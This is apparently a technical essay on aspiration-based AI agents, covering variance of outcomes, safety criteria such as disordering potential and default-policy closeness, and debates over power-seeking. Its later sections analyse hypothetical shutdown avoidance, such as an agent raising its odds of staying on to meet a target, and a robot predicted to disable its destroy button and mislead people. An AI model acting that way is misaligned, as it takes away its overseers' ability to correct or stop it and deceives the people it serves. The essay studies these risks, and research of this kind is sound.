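SatisfIA uses a geometric argument to explain why a target leaves more freedom than maximizing. A randomizing policy is a list of probabilities, so it is a point in a D-dimensional space. Usually only one policy, or a few nearly equivalent ones, maximizes a given score. An exact target for the expected Total is a single equation, so the policies that meet it normally form a set of dimension D − 1, which has no volume. A target interval replaces the equation with two inequalities, so the policies that meet it form a D-dimensional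 set with positive volume. By the same reasoning, an exact target for d metrics normally leaves a set of dimension D − d.

At the apple market, a memoryless policy consists of three numbers: the probability w of walking, the probability b of taking the bus, and the probability q of buying two packs at the market. The expected number of apples is

(w + 2b/3) · (3 + 3q)

Only one policy, w = q = 1, averages six apples. The policies that average exactly 2.5 form a curved surface. Those that average between 2 and 3 form a solid region with about 35 percent of the volume of all policies.

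In another of SatisfIA's examples, an agent has a week to add 14 apples to its stock, and each day it can harvest or eat up to six. Only one schedule adds the maximum of 42 apples, while 965,644 add exactly 14. Most of this freedom is available early in the week. An agent that puts off harvesting has to pick six apples a day at the end.

We can infer little about the set's contents from its size. For example, the surface for 2.5 apples includes the lottery in which the agent brings home either six apples or none.

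### The choice between successor aspirations

Suppose the agent has chosen an action with n possible successors and aspires to a single point e(a). It needs a point for each successor, which makes d · n numbers. The successor condition fixes the weighted average of these points and so imposes d equations. The valid splits therefore normally form a set of dimension

d · n − d = d(n − 1)

and the tracing map picks one of them.

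In the fruit errand with the taxi, there are two metrics and two shops, so the set has two dimensions. An agent that aspires to one apple and one orange can choose any of these splits, among others:

| | At the apple shop | At the orange shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing map | (4/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 4/3) |
| Same aspiration at both shops | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| One kind of fruit per shop | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

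The formula applies if e(a) lies in the interior of F(s, a) and every successor's feasible set has full dimension. If some of these sets have lower dimension, the formula becomes the sum of the dimensions of the successors' feasible sets minus the dimension of F(s, a). For the bus to the apple market, this gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The second term is 0 because a failed ride always yields nothing.

If the aspiration e(a) is a corner of the feasible set F(s, a), only one split is valid. A corner is the only point of F(s, a) that lies furthest out in some direction. Each successor's aspiration must then lie as far out in this direction as its own feasible set allows, because otherwise the agent could move one of them outwards and get an average beyond the corner. Two different splits can't both meet this condition, because swapping the aspiration at one successor where they differ would give another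 point of F(s, a) as far out as the corner. Every successor's aspiration is therefore a corner too, and the agent has to maximize some weighted sum of the metrics until the episode ends.

There is more freedom in the split over actions, where the agent also chooses the weights. If it mixes k actions with full-dimensional feasible sets, it chooses k points and k probabilities that add up to 1. The average has to match in d metrics, so the valid splits have dimension

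k · d + (k − 1) − d = (k − 1)(d + 1)

With three actions and two metrics, a split has six degrees of freedom. The algorithms use little of this freedom, because a fixed rule determines each action-aspiration. Once Dima and colleagues' agent has fitted a single point to each of its d + 2 candidates, the probabilities have only one degree of freedom left, and the agent removes it by making the free candidate as likely as possible.

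### Where the variance comes from

For point aspirations, every valid split leads to the same expected Total. We can see how the splits affect the variance by adding the Deltas the agent has received so far to its current aspiration. This sum starts at the original target and ends at the Total.

In between, the sum changes whenever the agent draws an action and whenever it learns the outcome. The first kind of change is zero on average because the action condition requires the action-aspirations to average to the state-aspiration. The second kind is also zero on average because of the successor condition. The sum is therefore a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value.

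Since each change averages zero whatever happened before, it is uncorrelated with all earlier changes. The variances of the changes therefore add up. In step t, let eₜ be the state-aspiration, aₜ the action the agent draws, and fₜ the Delta it receives. For one metric,

Var(Total) = Σ E[ ( eₜ(aₜ) − eₜ )² ] + Σ E[ ( fₜ + eₜ₊₁ − eₜ(aₜ) )² ], summed over all steps t

The first sum comes from the agent's own lotteries between actions, and the second from the splits over successors. With several metrics, squared distances replace the squares, and the result is the sum of the metrics' variances. If the Delta of a transition is random, its variance is added to the total. For this reason, SatisfIA's *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* notes that the planner may also need to know the expected squared Delta.

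*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) decomposes the return of ordinary policies in the same way. It treats the environment as an imaginary second agent that picks the next state, and calls the effects of the real agent's actions "skill" and those of the environment "luck". For an aspiration-based agent, "skill" would be a strange name for the action terms, since they come from the agent's random choice of actions.

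Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, derives the corresponding formula for the variance and points out that only the action terms remain in a deterministic environment. If the policy never randomizes, only the successor terms remain, and *UCB Momentum Q-learning* (2021) contains the formula in that form. With aspirations, the agent already knows the values in the formula, because the expected future Total in each state equals the aspiration it holds there. Under an ordinary policy, one has to calculate these expected values first.

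This also holds for intervals under SatisfIA's midpoint rule, with midpoints in place of single values. For the sets that Dima and colleagues use, the expected future Total may be any point in the current aspiration, and one has to calculate which point it is.

### The spread at the apple market

With a target of 2.5 apples, an agent that takes the bus has no lottery at home. After the ride, its aspiration is 3.75 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, which adds

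2/3 · (3.75 − 2.5)² + 1/3 · (0 − 2.5)² = 3.125

If the planner reaches the market, it randomizes between three and six apples. This lottery has a variance of 1.6875 and takes place two-thirds of the time, so it adds 1.125 to the total variance, which is 4.25.

If the agent instead walks with probability 5/6 and otherwise stays at home, its only lottery is the one at home, between three apples and none. The variance is 5/6 · 1/6 · 3² = 1.25. The table compares both with the two simple schemes that SatisfIA rejected:

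| Policy | Lottery at home | Ride | Purchase | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or stay at home, then buy one pack | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Take the bus | 0 | 3.125 | 1.125 | 4.25 |
| Choose between the extremes at every step | 5.31 | 0 | 1.21 | 6.52 |
| Choose once between six apples and none | 8.75 | 0 | 0 | 8.75 |

No policy with this target can have a variance below 1.25, because apples come in threes and the variance is smallest when the policy mixes only the two outcomes nearest the target. The last row shows the largest possible variance. By the Bhatia–Davis inequality, which Li also uses, the variance is at most (highest − mean) · (mean − lowest), which here is 3.5 · 2.5 = 8.75.

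SatisfIA proposed a simple measure for keeping the variance low, the *squared deviation of aspiration*:

SDA(s, a) = ( e(a) − e )² / ( high(s) − low(s) )²

An agent whose aspiration barely changes when it picks an action is supposed to end up close to its target. SDA is 0 for the bus, about 0.007 for walking and about 0.17 for staying at home. An agent that minimizes SDA therefore takes the bus, although this more than triples the variance. SDA covers only the agent's next lottery, but the bus's risk comes from what happens after the action.

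SatisfIA presents SDA as a toy example and advises against minimizing it strictly. There may be few actions with an SDA of zero, particularly late in an episode, which would leave little room for other criteria. Many members of the project also believe that some randomness makes an agent safer. They suggest drawing each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(−β · SDA), where a small β keeps the choice fairly random. This changes little at the apple market, where the agent takes the bus three-quarters of the time even with β = 0, because it takes the bus with certainty whenever either of its two candidates is the bus.

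Dima and colleagues suggest a similar one-step measure for sets, the Hausdorff distance between the action-aspiration and the state-aspiration. This is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. For a full-sized copy, it equals the distance the copy has moved, so it also leaves out the risk along the way.

### Less spread or fewer extremes

Choosing successor aspirations can involve a similar conflict. Suppose an action has two equally likely successors, where Delta is zero. The feasible intervals are 0 to 10 in one and 4 to 6 in the other, so the action's interval is 2 to 8. The agent aspires to 4.

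This is a third of the way up the action's interval, so the standard rule gives the successors aspirations of 3.33 and 4.67. The split adds 0.67² ≈ 0.44 to the variance. The agent could instead aspire to 4 in both states, which adds nothing. But 4 is the lowest feasible value in the state with the narrow interval, so the agent would have to minimize there until the end of the episode.

With one metric and two successors, the agent has one number to choose when it splits its aspiration. If it aspires to x in the state with the wide interval, it must aspire to 8 − x in the other, and x can be anything from 2 to 4. At x = 3.5, for example, the split adds 0.25 to the variance of the outcome, and neither aspiration is at an extreme. To find such a compromise, the agent has to consider both successors together, not only the one it reaches.

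A smaller spread at the split doesn't guarantee a smaller spread in the Total. If both states offer an action with a certain outcome for every value in their interval, the split is the only source of variance, and aspiring to 4 in both removes it. But if the only possible outcomes are 0 and 10 in one state and 4 and 6 in the other, the agent has to randomize to get an expected value between them. With the standard rule, the split then adds 0.44 to the variance and the later lotteries add 11.56. If the agent aspires to 4 in both states, the split adds nothing and the lotteries add 12. The variance is 12 for every valid split, so accepting an extreme aspiration here wouldn't reduce it.

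### Calculating the variance in advance

To take such later effects into account, Dima and colleagues calculate the second moment M, which is the expected square of the Total still to come. For one metric and point aspirations,

M(s, a, e(a)) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ f² + 2f · e(s′) + Σ p(a′) · M(s′, a′, e(a′)) ]

where f is the Delta f(s, a, s′), the outer sum runs over the successors s′, and the inner sum runs over the actions a′ the agent might take next. At terminal states the inner sum is zero. The formula follows from writing the Total as f plus a remainder R and expanding (f + R)² into f² + 2fR + R². The variance is then

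Var(s, a, e(a)) = M(s, a, e(a)) − e(a)²

The published version covers several metrics and aspiration sets. It uses squared lengths and dot products, and replaces e(s′) and e(a) with the agent's actual expected Totals.

For the bus, M at the market is 9 for one pack and 36 for two. The agent buys two packs a quarter of the time, so the average M there is 15.75. The bus reaches the market with probability 2/3, which gives M = 10.5 for the bus. Subtracting 2.5² gives 4.25 again.

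*Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) credits Sobel with deriving the first equations of this kind in 1982, for infinite-horizon processes with discounting. It also explains that the variance is computed from the second moment because, for a fixed policy, the equations for the mean and the second moment are linear, but the equation for the variance is not.

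The recursion requires the probabilities of all later actions, so the agent has to use the variant of the algorithm that calculates them. The agent also has to cover every combination of state and aspiration that might arise. With two candidates per step and two possible successors for each, there can be four such combinations after one step and over a million after ten. In a long episode, estimating the variance from simulated runs may be more practical.

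Finding the policy with the lowest variance is harder still, as the result by Mannor and Tsitsiklis suggests. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) stated that there was still no efficient way to optimize the mean and variance of accumulated rewards in processes with a fixed end, and proposed an algorithm to do so. An aspiration-based agent can accept a policy that may not have the lowest variance, for instance by comparing the variance of a few candidates.

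### On average or every time

How much the variance matters depends on how often the task comes up. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes two ways of judging a policy by a utility function u:

- u(E[Total]), the utility of the average outcome
- E[u(Total)], the average utility of the individual outcomes

The average outcome matters for a navigation system whose user commutes daily and cares about the average travel time over many months. The average utility matters for a patient who has only one chance to choose a treatment. If the utility function u is linear, the utility of the average outcome equals the average utility. For a target range, u is far from linear because it is 1 inside the range and 0 outside. The average outcome either lies in the range or doesn't, while the average utility is the probability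 that a single episode ends in the range.

If the user asks for 2 to 3 apples, all four policies in the variance table meet the request on average. But the share of trips that end with 2 to 3 apples is 83 percent for walking or staying at home, 50 percent for the bus, 25 percent for choosing between the extremes at every step, and zero for choosing between them only once. An agent that always walks and buys one pack succeeds every time. No trip can meet a target of exactly 2.5 apples.

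The household in SatisfIA's *Formal framework* post can accept getting the right number of apples only on average. It eats 21 apples a week and wants a reserve of five, so if it has x apples left, it gives the agent an aspiration of 21 + (5 − x). According to the post, the deviations should average out over the weeks. The rule does better than that because it corrects each deviation on the next trip. If the agent brings back four apples too few, the next aspiration is four higher. As long as that aspiration is feasible, the stock after shopping is off only by the deviation of the latest trip. If the household instead asked for 21 apples every week, the deviations would accumulate, and after a year the standard deviation of the stock would be about seven times that of a single trip.

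The variance also limits how likely a single episode is to miss the target by a wide margin. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of missing the target by k or more is at most Var / k². For walking or staying at home, the probability of missing 2.5 by at least two apples is at most 31 percent, and the actual probability is 17 percent. For the bus, the bound is above 100 percent and therefore uninformative.

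The way the agent randomizes matters even more in long episodes. Suppose an agent can collect zero or one point in each of 100 steps and has a target of 50. If it tosses one coin at the start to decide whether to collect a point at every step or at none, the standard deviation of its total is 50. If it tosses a coin at every step, the standard deviation is 5. With SatisfIA's clipping rule, the agent gets exactly 50 every time, as in the two-day apple example.

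### Checking an implementation

The conditions for a valid split translate directly into tests for a program.

The aspiration has to be feasible at every step. For one metric, it must lie between the lowest and highest feasible values. For several metrics, every corner of the aspiration must lie in the reference simplex. The feasibility test needs a small tolerance, since rounding can push an aspiration at the edge slightly outside. When an interval consists of a single value, the relative position is zero divided by zero, so SatisfIA sets it to 1/2.

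A test has to check both averages, so it must calculate the aspirations for all successors, not only for the one the agent reaches. The weighted averages must equal the original aspiration up to rounding if aspirations are single values, and lie inside it if they are sets.

The mean of simulated outcomes provides an independent check on the whole program. In 10,000 simulated bus trips with a target of 2.5 apples, the standard error is √4.25 / 100, or about 0.02, so the mean should nearly always be between 2.44 and 2.56. If the target is an interval, a mean inside it is only weak evidence that the program is correct. Under the midpoint rule, though, a tester can check that the mean matches the midpoint.

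The martingale also helps locate errors, including those in the model of the world. After each step, the program can record the Delta plus the new state-aspiration minus the action-aspiration. These differences should average zero for every action. If the bus gets through only half the time instead of two-thirds, they average −0.625 for an agent that rides with an aspiration of 2.5. After 100 rides, that average is more than three standard errors from zero.

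Finally, the program should count how often the aspiration is at an extreme of the feasible interval, excluding states where the interval is a single value. This can happen even when the mean is correct and the variance is low. With a target of 2.5 apples, for example, walking or staying at home has the lowest variance, but an agent that walks always arrives at the market with an extreme aspiration. With several metrics, the program can count the steps at which the center of the aspiration lies on the boundary of the reference simplex. If the reference policies are moderate, an aspiration at the edge may not lead to extreme behavior, but it still leaves the algorithm with fewer options.

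## Using the freedom for safety criteria

Harmful plans can satisfy the guarantee on the expected Total just as harmless ones can. SatisfIA and Dima and colleagues therefore give the agent additional criteria that score each available action by how risky it seems. The agent uses these scores to choose among the many ways of meeting its target.

### Where a criterion enters

A safety criterion affects only which candidate actions the agent draws. As long as the agent draws them from the right sets, it can find mixing probabilities that meet its aspiration. A bad criterion can therefore lead to dangerous behavior, but it can't move the expected Total out of the aspiration.

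This holds only if the agent applies the criterion before it calculates the probabilities. Suppose the agent is at home, wants 2.5 apples, and has decided to walk with probability 5/6 and stay otherwise. If a safety check then cancels every decision to stay, the agent always walks and gets three apples.

Banning actions before the draw is less of a problem, as long as enough of them remain. If the target is 2.5, the agent can still meet it without staying at home, provided it can take the bus. If both are banned, only walking remains, and no mixture averages 2.5. With several metrics, at least one action has to remain in every directional set. A designer who wants to rule out an action entirely can remove it from the model before the planner calculates what is feasible. The guarantee then covers every target the agent can still reach.

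### The seven-day apple harvest

Dima and colleagues distinguish *myopic* criteria, which use only numbers the agent already has at the current step, from *farsighted* ones, which depend on what happens later. Myopic criteria take little compute. SatisfIA tested two of them on its weekly harvest task, in which the agent has to add 14 apples to its stock by harvesting or eating up to six a day.

The first criterion, the *squared extremity of aspiration* (SEA), measures how far an action-aspiration is from the middle of the action's feasible interval. An aspiration near either end forces the agent to maximize or minimize later, so a low SEA should keep its behavior moderate.

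On the first day, harvesting a apples leaves a feasible interval from a − 36 to a + 36 for the whole week, with a as its midpoint. All these intervals contain 14, so every action keeps the aspiration of 14, and SEA is proportional to (14 − a)². The largest possible harvest, six apples, therefore has the lowest score. On the second day the remaining aspiration is eight apples, and the agent harvests six again because that is the closest possible harvest to eight. On the third day the remaining aspiration is two, so the agent harvests two apples and then rests for four days.

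The second criterion, the *squared extremity of Delta* (SED), scores the size of the current step. Here it is proportional to a², so doing nothing scores best. The agent can do nothing for four days, because it could still harvest 18 apples in the last three. If it also did nothing on the fifth day, it could harvest at most 12. It therefore harvests two apples that day, the best-scoring action that still allows a total of 14, and then has to harvest six on each of the last two days.

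SatisfIA also tried adding the two scores. Harvesting six apples on the first day scores (14 − 6)² + 6² = 100 and harvesting five scores 81 + 25 = 106, so the agent still starts with the maximum. The next table compares the schedules. Its last column gives the sum of the squared daily harvests, a rough measure of how extreme each schedule is.

| Criterion | Harvest on days 1 to 7 | Sum of squares |
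|---|---|---|
| Lowest SEA | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 76 |
| Lowest SED | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 76 |
| Lowest sum of SEA and SED | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more apple on one of the last three days | 58 |
| Equal harvests | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 28 |

SatisfIA attributes the problem to the use of one-step scores, which do not anticipate later actions. SED does not count the work left for later when the agent idles. SEA rewards the agent for moving its remaining aspiration towards the middle, even if the action that does so is extreme.

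The sum fails for a more specific reason. Suppose the agent still wants r apples and has n days left. If it harvests a apples today and spreads the rest evenly over the other days, the squares add up to

a² + (r − a)² / (n − 1)

which is smallest when a = r/n, or two apples on the first day. The sum of SEA and SED is proportional to a² + (r − a)², without the division by n − 1. It therefore scores each action as if the agent had to harvest everything else tomorrow. That is correct when two days remain, but on the first day there are six more days to come. To get the right weight for the future, the criterion has to take into account how the agent can act in it.

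### Disordering potential

One of the farsighted criteria concerns what could go wrong if the agent failed or turned against its users. The *disordering potential* of a state is meant to be the largest entropy of future states that the agent could cause from that state. Entropy measures unpredictability as the average of −log p, where p is the probability of what happens, so it is 0 when the outcome is certain and log n when n outcomes are equally likely. An agent that prefers low disordering potential avoids situations in which a malfunction could have very unpredictable effects. Dima and colleagues relate this to fail-safe design and, more loosely, to preventing power-seeking.

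The planner calculates the potential backwards, starting from 0 at terminal states. If it already knows the potential H(s′) of every successor, the potential of an action is

H(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( −log P(s′ | s, a) + H(s′) ), summed over all s′

The first term is the unpredictability of the outcome, and the second is the disorder the agent could cause afterwards. In state s, the most disorderly agent would choose its action probabilities p(a) to maximize

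Σ p(a) · ( H(s, a) − log p(a) )

where −log p(a) comes from the unpredictability of its own choice. The probabilities have to add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must not change the sum, so H(s, a) − log p(a) has to be the same for every action. Each p(a) is therefore proportional to exp H(s, a). Dividing by the total and inserting the result gives

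H(s) = log Σ exp H(s, a), summed over all actions

If every action has only one possible outcome, exp H(s) is the number of different action sequences available from s. It is 1 at a terminal state, and at each earlier state it is the sum of its values at the states that the possible actions lead to.

At the apple market the agent can buy one pack or two, so exp H is 2. Walking always leads there, so it also has the value 2. Staying at home has the value 1. For the bus, the success or failure of the ride contributes an entropy of about 0.64, and the market contributes 2/3 · log 2, or about 0.46. These add up to exactly log 3, so the bus has the value 3. The total at home is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. To cause as much disorder as possible, an agent would walk a third of the time, take the bus half of the time and stay at home the remaining sixth.

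The example also shows that the published recursion doesn't quite match the published definition. Dima and colleagues define the potential as the entropy of the sequence of states. If a failed ride ends in the same state as a day at home, only three sequences are possible: the market and one pack, the market and two packs, or home with nothing. Their entropy can't exceed log 3, but the recursion gives log 6 because it also counts which action the agent took. The two agree only when the outcome reveals the action. Under the recursion, a room with a hundred buttons that all do nothing would add log 100 to the potential.

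Even without this flaw, an action with low disorder is not necessarily safe. An action that ends the episode with certainty has a potential of 0, whatever it destroys. The potential also includes unpredictability that other people cause, if the model treats them as part of the environment. A neighbor who is free to choose among eight equally likely activities adds log 8 to the potential each day, so the agent could lower the potential by locking her in.

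Calculating the potential takes little computation compared with other farsighted criteria. The potential depends on the worst the agent could do, not on what it will do, so the planner needs only one backward pass through the process, whatever the aspiration. The planner does need the transition probabilities, and Dima and colleagues note that a learning agent without a model would have to learn these as well.

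### Staying close to a default policy

If the designer has a policy that people consider normal, such as one learned from watching humans do similar tasks, the agent can prefer actions that keep it close to this default policy. Dima and colleagues measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a single step, this is the average of log( p(a) / p⁰(a) ), where p(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a and p⁰(a) is the default policy's. It is 0 if the two probabilities are equal for every action. The criterion adds up the expected divergence over all remaining steps.

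The agent needs the score to draw its candidates, but it learns their probabilities only after the draw. Dima and colleagues suggest using an estimate such as 1/(d + 2) for the current step, which treats all d + 2 candidates as equally likely. Since the estimate is the same for every action, it doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking then depends only on −log p⁰(a) plus the expected divergence of the later steps, so the agent prefers actions that are common under the default policy and lead to situations where it can stay close to that policy.

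Suppose shoppers walk 60 percent of the time, take the bus 30 percent of the time and stay at home 10 percent of the time. At the market, 80 percent of them buy one pack and the rest buy two. For an agent with a target of 2.5 apples, walking scores 0.51 for the first step and 0.22 for the second, since the agent would then always buy one pack, for a total of 0.73. The bus scores 1.21, nearly all of it from the first step, because after a ride the agent would buy one or two packs about as often as the shoppers do. Staying at home scores 2.30.

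This criterion depends on human behavior, so it penalizes locking up a neighbor if people rarely do that. But it is only as good as the default policy. The score is infinite for any action the default policy never takes, so if a directional set contains only such actions, the criterion can't rank them and the agent needs another rule to choose one.

It also takes more computation because, as with the variance, the agent has to predict its own later behavior. Dima and colleagues expect a learning agent to need another round of training for this.

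### Leaving things as they were

SatisfIA also proposes *terminal state distance*, the expected distance between the last state of the episode and the first. An agent with a low score leaves the world much as it found it. If the successor state is terminal, the score is its distance from the starting state. Otherwise, the score is the average over the actions the agent might take next. This too requires the planner to know the agent's future policy.

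The main difficulty is choosing the distance. A distance that measures only the number of apples in stock is 14 for every schedule in the seven-day example, so it can't help to choose between them. A more detailed distance could include damage to the trees, but it would also include changes that other people make during the week, and the agent could reduce the distance by undoing them. Damage that the agent does and repairs before the end doesn't count.

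Unlike the other two scores, this one can also be used as an evaluation metric. Its Delta is zero until the last step, when it equals the distance between the final and the starting state. If the user sets an upper limit on it in the initial aspiration, the agent is guaranteed to respect that limit on average. The planner no longer has to predict the agent's later policy, but it has to handle one more metric.

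### Combining several criteria

Each criterion misses some kinds of harm, so a designer will probably want to use several. The easiest way to combine them is to add up weighted scores. The scores have to be on comparable scales, for instance between 0 and 1, and the designer has to justify the weights. A sum also lets a good score on one criterion compensate for a bad score on another.

SatisfIA suggests limiting such trade-offs with a formula that economists use for production with several inputs. If L₁, L₂ and so on are risk scores between 0 and 1, and the weights bᵢ add up to 1, the combined score is

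L = 1 − ( Σ bᵢ · (1 − Lᵢ)^ρ )^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1, L is the weighted sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, L approaches the worst of the individual scores. For example, suppose one action scores 0 on the first criterion and 0.9 on the second, while another scores 0.5 on both, and lower scores are better. With equal weights, the weighted sum is 0.45 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, so the agent prefers the first. With ρ = −1, L is 0.82 for the first action and still 0.5 for the second, so the agent prefers the second.

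The agent can also apply the criteria one after another as filters. It keeps only the actions whose score on the first criterion is within the best tenth of the range between the lowest and highest scores, then filters these by the second criterion, and so on. At least one action always remains, so an agent that filters each directional set separately keeps its guarantee. But the filter is relative, so if every action is dangerous, the least dangerous ones still pass. The order of the criteria also matters, because a later criterion can't restore an action that an earlier one removed.

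For the final choice of action, SatisfIA and Dima et al. recommend the same kind of draw as for SDA, a *softmin* draw with probabilities proportional to exp(−β · L). Actions with a lower score L are more likely, but none is certain or excluded.

Suppose the agent at the apple market uses disordering potential as its only criterion and has a target of 2.5 apples. The bus has the highest potential, so the agent takes it less often as β grows. It takes the bus 75 percent of the time with β = 0, 55 percent with β = 1 and 26 percent with β = 3. The average is 2.5 apples in every case.

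If it is unclear which β to use, SatisfIA suggests fixing the ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely actions. The agent then sets β to a constant η divided by the difference between the highest and lowest scores, which makes the ratio e^η. When there are many actions, the agent may still be unlikely to pick a good one. If the ratio is ten, and one good action competes with 1,000 bad ones that share the worst score, the agent picks the good action only about 1 percent of the time. Filtering out the worst actions before the softmin draw helps with this problem. The rule also magnifies differences when all the scores are nearly equal.

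### Why not simply pick the safest action?

A SatisfIA agent calculates a risk score but deliberately ignores it some of the time, because the score is itself an objective that people wrote, and they may have forgotten some aspect of safety. An agent that locks up the neighbor to reduce disorder would be exploiting such a gap. This is also the argument against maximizing reward, so it would be inconsistent to accept it for the task but not for the safety criteria.

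Dima and colleagues add an idea from quantilizers, that an action drawn at random from the adequate ones is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This is plausible when harm requires precise planning, as with an elaborate fraud, but less so when harm comes from carelessness, since most ways of driving a truck through a market are harmful. Heitzig made a related point in a discussion with readers of the sequence, that the unsafe ways of meeting a target may not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them. He therefore relies more on explicit safety criteria than on randomness.

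The risk from choosing actions at random also grows with the number of steps. If each draw has an independent 1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in 100 steps is 63 percent. A larger β would reduce this chance if the score is right, but if the score is wrong, the planner would more strongly favor actions that the score mistakenly rates as safe. Neither SatisfIA nor Dima and colleagues give a rule for balancing these effects.

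### Targets that conflict with other people's goals

One reader of the sequence objected that the real danger is conflicting goals, whether or not the agent maximizes. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still conclude that people could shut it down, and that getting rid of them is the most reliable way to get its paperclips.

An aspiration-based agent has less reason than a maximizer to prevent its own shutdown, because it only needs to meet its target on average. Suppose the target is 100 paperclips and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will shut the agent down before it makes any. The agent can accept this risk and still average 100 by making about 111 paperclips whenever it stays on. But if it can make at most 105, it can average 100 only by making a shutdown less likely. An ambitious target thus gives the agent much the same incentive as maximizing would.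 A safety criterion can't remove this incentive, because the agent uses the criterion only to choose among plans that meet the target.

Heitzig agreed in his reply that conflicting goals are a severe problem. He said he wants the system to reject tasks that would probably interfere with other people's goals, and suggested that a kind of human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. He described aspirations as a potentially necessary part of safety, but not a complete plan for it.

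### Turner's argument about power-seeking

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has a more general objection. Earlier theorems showed that for most reward functions in certain environments, the best policies keep options open and avoid being switched off, because having more options makes it more likely that the best outcome is among them. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend this beyond optimal agents by proving that agents tend to seek power whenever their way of making decisions is *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing the goal can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. In *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner lists satisficers among the designs the theorems cover, along with quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over plans. He has also claimed that no scheme based on expected utility can escape the problem.

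Heitzig replied that he could not find a formal proof of this last claim. The argument for it seemed to him to rest on counting outcomes, and therefore on the assumption that the agent chooses at random from all acceptable plans. His agents choose by explicit safety criteria, so he did not see how the claim applied to them.

For example, suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and reach B, C or D. One of the four outcomes is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, and the target is an expected value of 1/2. The agent must therefore reach the valuable outcome half of the time, and can choose freely among the other three the rest of the time.

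If it chooses among those three at random, it stays on with probability 1/2 when A is the valuable outcome and 5/6 otherwise. Averaged over the four possible goals, it stays on three-quarters of the time. So an agent that isn't maximizing anything still shows the tendency Turner describes. If the agent instead has a criterion that favors switching off, it stays on exactly half the time under every goal.

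Heitzig's reply therefore seems right about agents with a suitable criterion. Turner's explanation of the claim concerns procedures that depend only on the plans' expected utility, which excludes those using a criterion based on what the agent does to its surroundings. However, the entire improvement in the example comes from the criterion. The target only allows the agent to apply it, and the agent still has to stay on half of the time to do its job. With a weak criterion or a small β, the agent would move back towards staying on three-quarters of the time.

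### From limiting the agent's power to increasing people's

Whether the criteria make an agent safer in practice is an open question. Dima and colleagues report no experiment that measures a gain in safety. SatisfIA announced further posts about simple test environments and farsighted criteria, but neither topic has its own post in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*.

In the discussion with readers, Heitzig named measures of the agent's power as an important class of criteria. His later work concerns the power of the people around the agent. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure based on how many different goals a person could achieve. For each possible goal, the agent estimates the probability that the person would achieve it if they had that goal. The person's power is the base-2 logarithm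 of the sum of the squares of these probabilities. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, has zero bits, because 4 · (1/2)² = 1. Squaring the probabilities rewards the agent for making the person's options more reliable.

This measure and disordering potential can favor opposite actions. A neighbor who is free to choose among eight activities adds to the potential disorder, but that choice also gives her three bits of power. A robot designed to preserve her power has a reason to leave the door unlocked.

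When the robot adds up several people's power, it gives more weight to those with little. In the 2025 version, if the robot takes away one person's last choice between two options, it can't make up for this by giving any amount of extra power to someone who already has such a choice.

Heitzig and Potham tested the measure in a small grid with one human and a locked door blocking the human's way. The robot did not know where the human wanted to go, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This is encouraging, but five successes in one tiny environment don't show how the measure would work among many people with conflicting plans. The test also gives little evidence about aspiration-based planning, because the robot had no aspiration and human power was its only objective.

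The robot maximizes this objective only softly, choosing at random with a rule similar to softmin that makes higher-scoring options more likely. Even so, the approach departs from SatisfIA's original plan, where the safety score helped the agent choose among ways of doing a task. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a revised measure from a list of axioms. They still don't maximize it fully, because the model may be wrong and the measure will almost certainly miss some subtle aspects of power.

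They also predict behavior that many users would not want. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently deprive people of its help. The robot might also gain more power than it gives, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. And it might mislead people about one another's behavior if false beliefs helped them coordinate. These predictions come from theoretical analysis, some of it informal, and the paper leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

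Heitzig and Potham mention that a robot could pursue another objective with human power as a constraint, for instance by never letting that power fall below its initial level. They warn that this might make the task impossible. An aspiration-based agent could use the measure of human power as a criterion for drawing candidate actions, which would leave its guarantee intact. It would then prefer actions that preserve people's power, but it could not ensure that this power stays above any particular level.

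## Other ways to update a target during an episode

An agent that splits its aspiration carries a target for the expected future Total and revises it so that the revisions average out. Other methods also carry something from step to step but update it by different rules, which work better for some tasks.

### Subtracting what has arrived

The simplest rule is to subtract each reward from the target, so an agent that wants ten apples and gets three then wants seven more. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed training a neural network on past episodes to predict which action the agent took, given the state and the reward it went on to collect. A user can then enter a desired reward and let the network pick the actions. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam et al., 2019) turned this into a working algorithm. Its command consists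 of a desired return and a number of steps. After each step, the agent reduces the desired return by the reward it received and the number of steps by 1. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) uses the same subtraction with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models.

Both groups mainly wanted their agents to score highly. Srivastava and colleagues train on the best episodes so far, and note that the agent may then not reliably produce a low return when asked for one.

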